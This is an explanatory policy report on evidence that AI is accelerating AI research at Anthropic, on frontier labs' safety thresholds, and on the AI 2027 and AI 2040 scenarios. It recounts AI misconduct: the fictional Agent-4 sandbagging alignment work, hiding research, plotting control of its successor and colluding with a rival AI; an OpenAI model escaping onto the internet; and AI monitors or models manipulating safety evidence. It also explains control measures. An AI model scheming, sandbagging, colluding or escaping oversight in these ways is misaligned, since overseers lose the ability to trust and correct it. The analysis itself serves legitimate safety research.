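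Davidson's argument and Cotra's estimate both assume that compute for experiments did not grow unusually fast. Tadepalli rejects this assumption. If compute grew in step with AI labour, a threefold software speedup would need only three times the labour instead of nine, and the data would be much weaker evidence on whether labour can substitute for chips. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how much compute it has used for experiments each quarter.

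### What code and staff surveys add

Other evidence about researchers' productivity suggests a less than tenfold uplift. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each of its engineers contributed about eight times as much code per day as in the years before 2025, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, code and everything else mattered equally, and AI helped only with the code, research output would rise by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight.

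The figure would be lower if much of the code is not very useful. AI tends to write longer programs than people do, and when code takes little effort to write, people are tempted to build tools they would once have done without. If only a third of the code is useful by pre-AI standards, the uplift is about 1.6. The figure would be higher if AI also helps researchers choose experiments or interpret results.

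If Cotra's first two steps are run backwards, an uplift of 2.8 implies software progress about 1.7 times as fast and an overall speedup of 1.3 to 1.5. An uplift of 1.6 implies an overall speedup of only 1.1 to 1.2. The code data therefore support an acceleration towards the bottom of METR's range. They cover April to June and predate some of the internal models that Anthropic's researchers were using by October, so both estimates could be right for their dates.

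Cotra cites informal polls of Anthropic's employees in October to support the higher number. On average, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But employees voted with emoji reactions in the company chat, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A person can also become much faster at the tasks they hand to AI while still spending most of the week on other things, such as waiting for a training run to finish.

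METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which used a staff survey to help argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, such as its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, a period the company now appears to have entered.

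People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task, so it could measure the effect without relying on their impressions. By February 2026, however, developers were withholding the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) therefore considered its newer estimate of the speedup a likely lower bound, and expected the bias to grow as AI improved. A fall in developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have added to the bias.

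Surveys thus probably overstate the effect of AI, while trials now probably understate it. But even a threefold labour uplift, well below Cotra's estimate, would produce an overall speedup of around 1.4. The onset has probably begun at Anthropic, but the evidence is not good enough to conclude that AI has doubled the rate of progress there. Full automation has not arrived. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

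### Why the evidence arrives late

The public learned about the near-doubling months after Anthropic had evidence of it. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant acceleration from AI but put it below a factor of 2. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

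In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly described the acceleration implied by one of its leading indicators as "less than two". METR calculated from private figures that it was 1.97, so the statement was correct, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

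METR's review came out on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15. At a speedup of 2, that is enough time for more than seven months of progress at the former pace. Faster reporting could have removed most of this delay without any improvement in measurement, because Anthropic had the figures and the public did not.

Some delay would remain even if Anthropic published every score immediately. If AI suddenly made researchers more productive, their ideas would still have to work in small experiments and then go into a large training run of perhaps three months before anyone could test a finished model, and a single model cannot establish a trend. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, the index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year, and the gap between the new trend and the old one grows by little more than one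 point a month. If a typical model lands up to three points off the trend, the gap takes about two and a half months to exceed this scatter, and telling a lasting change from a single jump takes longer.

Together with the training run, this makes the delay at least about half a year. If research is moving twice as fast, it makes a year's progress at the former pace in that time. A rule that waits for the index to show a doubling would therefore take effect well after the doubling. The faster research was accelerating, the later the rule would take effect relative to the danger.

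Informed outsiders did not foresee the change either. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has built models of AI takeoff, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A slowdown that depended on outside forecasts would probably not have started by October.

### When benchmarks run out

METR's other main measure, the time horizon, has a similar problem. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's latest results, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show that the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks, from around an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

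Such a scale is hard to extend to longer tasks. Somebody usually has to spend more than three working days on a task to establish that it takes 27 hours, and METR needs many tasks and several people. If the doubling continues for another year, the horizon will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

When long tasks are scarce, a few successes or failures can change the result a lot. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A government could not use such a measurement to tell whether a developer had passed a limit this spring or would pass it next spring.

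The tasks also leave out much of what makes a good researcher. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so models have improved fastest at the kind of task that is easiest to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how models did on some tasks METR added that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

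These failures are some of the best evidence that full automation is not imminent, and their disappearance may be a useful warning sign. Judgment is one of the main things people still contribute to AI research, so a model that regularly designed evaluations METR wanted to use would have overcome one of the remaining obstacles to full automation, even if its coding benchmark scores had barely changed.

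### Which signs could come earlier

The most useful early signs, such as gains in training efficiency, are inside the companies. Researchers can test a new algorithm in small runs and estimate how much compute it saves long before anyone trains a large model with it, though it may save less in large runs. A steady increase in the rate of such savings would show software progress accelerating months before the benchmark index does. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them.

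Tests of research ability can also detect progress that a general index misses. The August risk report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work. The research score matters more for a slowdown aimed at automated research, because a model can speed up its developer's research without being much better at anything else.

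Knowing when staff get access to new models would also help. METR recorded when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Without these dates, an outsider watching product launches could think a company was two months from its next advance when its researchers had already been using it for weeks. Developers also forecast how their next model will perform, and METR had access to some of those forecasts. A forecast could trigger a slowdown before the training run began, when stopping is easiest and nobody yet depends on the new model.

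A company could also track the work more directly by measuring how long it takes to get from an idea to a result, how many experiments its researchers run, and what share of those experiments AI completes without correction. These measures respond to automation almost immediately, but they are the least direct measures of progress, as the eightfold rise in code illustrates. Ten times as many experiments may produce hardly any more discoveries.

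In May 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators alongside its survey. Such indicators can give earlier warning. The 1.97 in the private August figures came from one, more than two months before METR's public estimate. But with an uncertainty of even 10 percent, the true figure could have been 1.8 or 2.2. If reaching 2 had been the trigger, the decision would have depended on measurement error and on the company that did the measuring.

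Early signs will produce more false alarms than late ones, so it makes sense for them to trigger less disruptive responses. A jump in training efficiency or in scores on a research test could trigger a short waiting period for the newest model and bring in outside assessors. If the next models confirmed the acceleration, a longer slowdown could follow, with the assessors already inside the company.

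## What do developers' policies require at the threshold?

Leading developers' frontier safety policies already include rules for responding to signs of automated AI research. Each policy lists dangerous levels of AI capability and the safeguards the developer plans to have ready when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such a policy.

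The three most relevant policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*; and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April. Each has an AI research threshold, but only OpenAI's policy includes a general requirement to halt, which applies at about a fivefold speedup or once a model is a superhuman researcher. Anthropic's threshold is lower, at a twofold speedup. The company concluded in November 2026 that it had met it, but that did not require it to slow down.

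| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and looks set to accelerate further | High: each researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | In the 2025 wording: AI substantially accelerates AI progress, or a model could do all the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost |
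| One model's ability or overall pace | Either | High: a model's ability. Critical: either | Either |
| What must follow | Security research, record-keeping, alignment and safeguard testing, risk reports with outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Adequate security; lower risk before external or high-risk internal deployment |
| Halt to development | Only in two cases that depend on competitors | Yes, at Critical, until safeguards are ready | None if security is adequate |
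| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and a trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| How the policy can change | The board approves changes after consulting the trust | OpenAI revises it, and may adjust safeguards if a rival lacks them | Google DeepMind reviews and revises it periodically |

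### When each threshold applies

Anthropic reaches its threshold under either of two conditions. The first is that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers for at most five times what those employees cost. The second is that Anthropic observes AI capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

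Anthropic illustrates a doubling with an example in which training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, which together make training nine times as effective. Two such years make it 81 times as effective, so doubling the pace means achieving an 81-fold gain in one year. As Cotra's estimate showed, this is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity.

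Comparing progress with the fastest earlier stretch makes it less likely that a run of good luck will be mistaken for automation, but it can also raise the threshold. Suppose Anthropic's models normally gained 15 points a year on a capability index, but gained 20 a year over three generations before AI contributed much. The threshold would then be 40 points a year instead of 30. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speedup. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold could therefore depend on which months count as the baseline.

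In July, Anthropic also specified that the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it down by as much. This exclusion makes some sense, because if AI tripled the pace while a chip shortage cut it to a third, the overall pace and the warning time would stay the same. But the company would already depend heavily on AI systems to do its research, which would give them opportunities for sabotage. If the chip shortage then ended, the pace could triple within months.

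OpenAI's policy sets two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if AI lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep that up for several months. OpenAI's example is making an improvement in four weeks as large as the one from its o1 model to o3.

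The test of sustained pace would work badly as a trigger for a slowdown. In the earlier example with a two-year gap, suppose the first sign of misalignment appears just as progress becomes five times as fast. Waiting three months to confirm the pace would use up 15 of the gap's 24 months, and the remaining nine would pass in less than two.

The test of research ability could apply sooner, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a superhuman research scientist from a model that already outperforms people at narrow research tasks.

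Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its framework set two for AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The April 2026 revision added lower levels at which milder safeguards apply, including one for a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation.

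The company sets alert thresholds meant to give notice before a model reaches a critical level. It can also use its own records of how much AI speeds up its research, reasoning that nobody else is likely to try harder to get research out of its models. But the framework ties the full capability assessment to a model's first external deployment, which may come well after the company's own researchers have started using the model.

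### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind must do next

Under its framework, Google DeepMind can keep developing a model that has reached one of its AI research levels as long as it judges that the model's weights are adequately secured. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The company must also reduce the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level before it deploys the model externally, or internally in a way it considers high-risk. The framework expressly exempts further development from this second condition.

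Even the security condition is flexible, because the company may count its protection as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Weak security at one company could justify weak security at another. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April revision an improvement overall but its governance section thin, and criticises its reliance on internal judgment. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a corporate governance body must approve the argument that a model is safe before general release.

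At the High threshold, OpenAI must strengthen security and may not deploy the model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and must halt development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI has never defined those safeguards. The halt could therefore last indefinitely, or end as soon as OpenAI writes a standard it already meets.

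OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides which to require. According to the same critique, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) describes a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework for legal compliance in May, but it still handles the most serious risks under the *Preparedness Framework*.

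OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, which has the same two levels, has already led to a dispute over what counts as Critical. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability, got onto the open internet and attacked another company. He argues that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needs to explain how the threshold works. The article also mentions a narrower reading, under which Critical might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. An AI research threshold would be even easier to dispute, since it may depend on an average over many projects rather than a single incident.

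### How Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop

If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic's original policy required the company to put matching safeguards in place before training or deploying models further. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development. It kept the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, and required itself to make a positive case that its models were still far enough below each threshold. In March 2025, it split the AI research threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress.

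These commitments left some room for delay. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed interim measures when a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not introduce immediately. But the basic rule was still that safeguards had to keep up with capabilities, whatever other companies did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that rule. Anthropic now separates what it expects to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its main reason is that the overall risk depends on what every frontier developer does. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged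 that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

A second reason is that the company found it too rigid to list controls for future models whose abilities it could not foresee. It prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, and admits that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as strong.

Anthropic did keep two conditional commitments to delay development and deployment. Both concern what it calls a "highly capable" model, one that crosses its AI research threshold:

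- If Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

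In a close race with at least one careless competitor, neither condition holds. The old rule would have set Anthropic back the most in this situation, but this is also when safeguards are most likely to fall behind. The remaining commitments mostly require delay when Anthropic can delay without losing much ground. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but nobody can check compliance with that statement of intent.

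The course page *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0* reports that SaferAI, an organisation that rates such policies, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, moving the company from "moderate" to "weak". SaferAI objected to the loss of the pause commitment and to the replacement of quantitative thresholds with qualitative ones. The page also presents the argument that a pause clause is valuable because it commits the company in advance, so a policy without one is less credible.

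Anthropic's argument is a strong reason not to stop for years while others race ahead, but a weaker reason to drop every unconditional delay. A leading company could keep a smaller commitment, such as waiting a few weeks before using each new model for research, even if no other company joined it. This would also give competitors something to match, whereas if every company's promise depends on the others moving first, none of them has to act.

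Between February and July, Anthropic revised the policy four more times, and two of the revisions changed the AI research threshold. Some changes strengthened oversight. In April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. But Anthropic can change the policy without advance public notice if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose the change and the board approves it after consulting the trust.

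The trust's influence comes mainly through the board. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove directors who will make up a majority. On most other shareholder votes, a company run by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1 percent of the voting power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals without it. If that reading is right, the people who decide whether AI research has become dangerously fast are also responsible for speeding it up.

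### The determination of November 2026

The first test of Anthropic's revised threshold came as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it admitted that this had happened before, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

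Anthropic's November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports on the safety and abilities of the company's newest model. Anthropic does not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain, and writes that the model does not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers. The two documents are consistent because the company can meet the threshold based on pace, or on a forecast, without any one model meeting it on ability.

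Anthropic has not published that forecast. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. METR could not pass on the forecasts it had seen, because Anthropic redacted them. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days later.

Under the policy, Anthropic's plan for the threshold includes ambitious research on security against the best-equipped attackers, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and internal testing of its safeguards that outperforms the work of outsiders paid to find weaknesses. Anthropic must also publish its progress in risk reports that are subject to review by at least one independent expert.

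The measure most directly relevant to automated research is what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company will keep central logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the company's published principles for its models. If an AI agent altered the data used to train a successor, a reviewer could later trace the change to that agent and examine the rest of its work, even if nobody noticed at the time.

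Such records could reveal the first sign of misalignment sooner, and they would help people decide how far back to go if they had to discard compromised work. But when AI systems produce more logs than people can read, other AI systems have to do most of the reading. If these monitors share the faults of the systems they check, they may overlook the same problems. Anthropic warns in its industry recommendations that AI systems at this stage might manipulate much of the evidence about their own safety.

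The policy sets no deadline for this record-keeping. Anthropic completed one of the other measures before announcing that it had met the threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on October 6, nearly three months ahead of schedule, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with the results of its public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to look for such weaknesses. That work concerned safeguards against biological weapons, so it does little to protect against a misaligned model inside the company.

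None of these measures limits how fast Anthropic may train models or how much research it may hand them. Only the two commitments about competitors could have required a slowdown. Nothing in the filing, as Zinner describes it, suggests that Anthropic had clear evidence of a large lead, or strong evidence that every relevant rival had contained the risk. The company wrote only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish more. Anthropic did voluntarily pause general releases of new advanced models on November 30, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

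The form of the determination may have weakened its effects further. A heavily redacted risk report must get a full outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model, but a company that meets the threshold only because of what it expects from future models can argue that it does not have such a model yet. The 30-day deadline for publishing a new risk analysis begins only when Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so a forecast does not trigger it. Without such a determination, risk reports can be up to six months apart.

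### Triggers for a slowdown

Anthropic avoided a delay by acting on a forecast instead of waiting for benchmarks, which is how an early trigger should work. But the threshold mainly triggered preparations that could take longer than the available warning time. A developer that needs particular safeguards at a speedup of 2 therefore has to start work on them well before then. Anthropic acknowledges that it might make sense to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements.

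OpenAI's policy has the opposite weakness. Its halt would slow development a great deal, but its test of sustained pace might not be met until the warning time was almost gone. A policy could combine a trigger near Anthropic's twofold speedup with a limited, automatic version of OpenAI's response, such as a temporary ban on using the newest model for research.

The public found out that Anthropic had met the threshold because the company disclosed it in a document for investors. US securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such documents, whereas a company that breaks its own safety policy may face little more than criticism. The trust could have asked for an outside review of the August risk report but, as Mowshowitz notes, had not. If the law required companies to tell a regulator when they cross a threshold, and to provide the evidence, disclosure would depend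 less on whether a company happened to be selling shares.

Finally, the timing depends on the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's current policy, the threshold takes effect when the company determines that it has been met. OpenAI was more cautious with its cybersecurity threshold, announcing that it "cannot rule out" that a newer model had reached Critical. If Anthropic had used the same standard for AI research, its threshold would probably have taken effect in the summer, months before the determination. METR could not rule out that the July models had already crossed it, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

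## What happens in the AI 2027 slowdown ending, and what do its authors now recommend?

Developers' policies leave open how a company would actually slow down once its own AI did most of the research. The most detailed account is a work of fiction, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month until its leaders must decide whether to keep using a model that may be working against them. In one ending OpenBrain races on and AI kills everyone, and in the other the company slows down and people stay in control.

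AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project. He and his co-authors meant the scenario as a prediction rather than a recommendation. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster.

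They wrote the racing ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would be most likely to leave people in control, starting from the same crisis. That ending therefore shows how a late slowdown might succeed, but it is not a prediction that one would.

### The pace before the crisis

AI 2027 tracks the pace of research with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain makes three weeks of algorithmic progress in one week. The multiplier covers only software, which AI 2027 assumes, as in Cotra's main example, to have supplied about half of past progress. A multiplier of m therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of (m + 1)/2.

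| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a coding assistant that needs close management | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top research engineers | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | The systems in use just before Agent-4 | 25 | 13 |
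| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher | 50 | 25.5 |

METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic in October 2026 corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4, close to the one AI 2027 gives for January 2027. In the story, the vote on whether to slow down comes only nine months later, in October 2027.

### What persuades OpenBrain to slow down

Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, but rewards honesty only when someone can check it. The model ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain.

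In September 2027, OpenBrain has the older Agent-3 test Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when it adds random noise to them. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do the work badly without anyone noticing. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models have shown that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably find or remove such scheming.

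This evidence is inconclusive, since the probes often raise false alarms. DeepCent, the leading Chinese project, is only two months behind. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but OpenBrain's leaders hesitate.

Then a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Under public pressure, the government puts officials alongside company leaders on a new Oversight Committee. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and monitoring while research continues at almost full speed, but the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

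### How the slowdown works

The committee keeps Agent-4 running at first. Its half a million copies had been communicating through a shared memory made of long lists of numbers, which people can't read. OpenBrain locks this memory, so the copies have to message each other in English. Weaker models can read all of these messages, and the alignment team uses the lies found in them to train a lie detector.

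OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five and makes groupthink less likely. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research into how models work internally. Every copy claims that the results are too complicated for people to understand. But when the researchers ask for details, the copies, unable to coordinate, contradict each other. Agent-4 had mostly solved how to read a model's internal workings and was hiding the solution to use in controlling its successor. OpenBrain now has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

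Next, OpenBrain builds a model called Safer-1, which has to reason in written English. The researchers avoid training this reasoning to look good, since that could teach a model to hide bad intentions. The change lowers the multiplier to 20, from the 70 that Agent-4 had reached. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without writing the plot down. Researchers can therefore try a training method, read the model's reasoning to see which goals it learned, and adjust the method. By January 2028 this process has produced Safer-2, which is aligned and whose reasoning people can read. Safer-2 can follow the reasoning of the next model, Safer-3, which people can't fully follow themselves.

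To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, in November 2027 to close the advanced AI projects of the five next-largest American developers and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The developers' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's.

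China now fears it will fall hopelessly behind and wants both sides to slow down. The two governments discuss a treaty but can't agree, mainly because neither wants to be seen giving in. DeepCent suspects its own model is misaligned too, but it can't risk stopping, so it tries a quick fix, which fails.

By July 2028 the US and China both have superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The Chinese system secretly offers to betray its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space, and the stronger American system accepts. The two systems design a treaty under which both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. Two years later, the Chinese system helps overthrow the Communist Party. The American slowdown therefore leaves the problem of a rival that keeps racing to a superintelligence, which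 solves it only because it happens to be aligned and on the stronger side.

### A delay of four months

By December 2027, about two months after the vote, the slowdown has used up OpenBrain's entire lead. The company pulls ahead again by February, when Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200 against 150 for DeepCent's model. The slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 in the racing ending to April 2028.

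Even during those months, research is extremely fast by today's standards. A multiplier of 20 means a year of algorithmic progress every 18 days, and speeds up research overall by a factor of about 10. OpenBrain mostly replaces a very fast model that nobody can understand with a somewhat slower one that people can understand. It can also solve alignment quickly because AI systems do most of the intellectual work, which the authors think would take hundreds of top human researchers many years.

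The slowdown ends because of competition. When OpenBrain builds Safer-4, its first superintelligence, some researchers ask for more time, but OpenBrain doesn't wait because DeepCent is too close behind. AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe.

The ending depends on at least four things going right:

- **The warning is clear enough.** Agent-4 leaves traces that an older model can find, and somebody leaks the memo. A more careful schemer might have left only a few alarms that were easy to dismiss.
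- **The lead is long enough.** With a rival two weeks behind instead of two months, OpenBrain would have lost its lead almost as soon as it switched to a weaker model.
- **The government can merge the projects.** It has to take over the computing power of five companies within weeks, without long court cases or mass resignations.
- **Alignment research succeeds within months.** The researchers need to find a training method that works, and one that also works on the much more capable models that follow.

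If each of these had an independent 70 percent chance of going right, all four would go right only about 24 percent of the time.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares the slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. He thinks *AI 2027*'s authors wrote a good outcome to show that one was possible in theory. They largely agree. *AI 2027* itself warns that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and relies partly on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles". The authors stand by the decision to slow down, but not by many of the story's other choices. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something similar, and challenge them to publish their own scenarios.

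The other main criticism is that the ending concentrates power. After the merger, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the world's most capable AI, and Congress has little say. All members must approve any change to the AI's governing principles, and each can read the others' conversations with it, which makes it harder for one faction to plot against the rest. But these safeguards protect the members from each other more than they protect the public.

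AI 2027 raises this problem but doesn't resolve it. It predicts that the committee will eventually either hand its power to democratic institutions or keep it permanently, and it describes both outcomes as plausible. The danger arises because OpenBrain absorbs its domestic rivals to win back the lead it loses by slowing down, which leaves nobody outside the project who can check it.

### The proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040

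In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan that it does recommend. *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030, when the group would otherwise expect it, to 2040. The group calls this Plan A, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". Plan B is to sabotage Chinese projects to gain time. Plan C, in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, roughly matches the slowdown in AI 2027. Plan D is to race, and Plan S is to shut everything down.

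Plan A centres on a ban on rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists three further principles. Developers would publish their research, including model designs and training methods. Several companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities, so that no single project could build an overwhelming lead. Progress would also be reversible, because each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since the agreement.

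Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed to the new scenario, explains its stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. After several alarming advances in the late 2020s, an American president proposes joint regulation to China. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them. They also trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take a year or two to develop.

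In the early 2030s, companies keep training better models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AI systems then spend several years working on alignment, medicine and other problems.

People don't have to trust the AI systems fully during this time. The data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and developers keep their models' reasoning readable because they would no longer gain much by making it unreadable. Around 2040, if alignment has succeeded, governments give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. The AI systems go on to superintelligence only after this handover.

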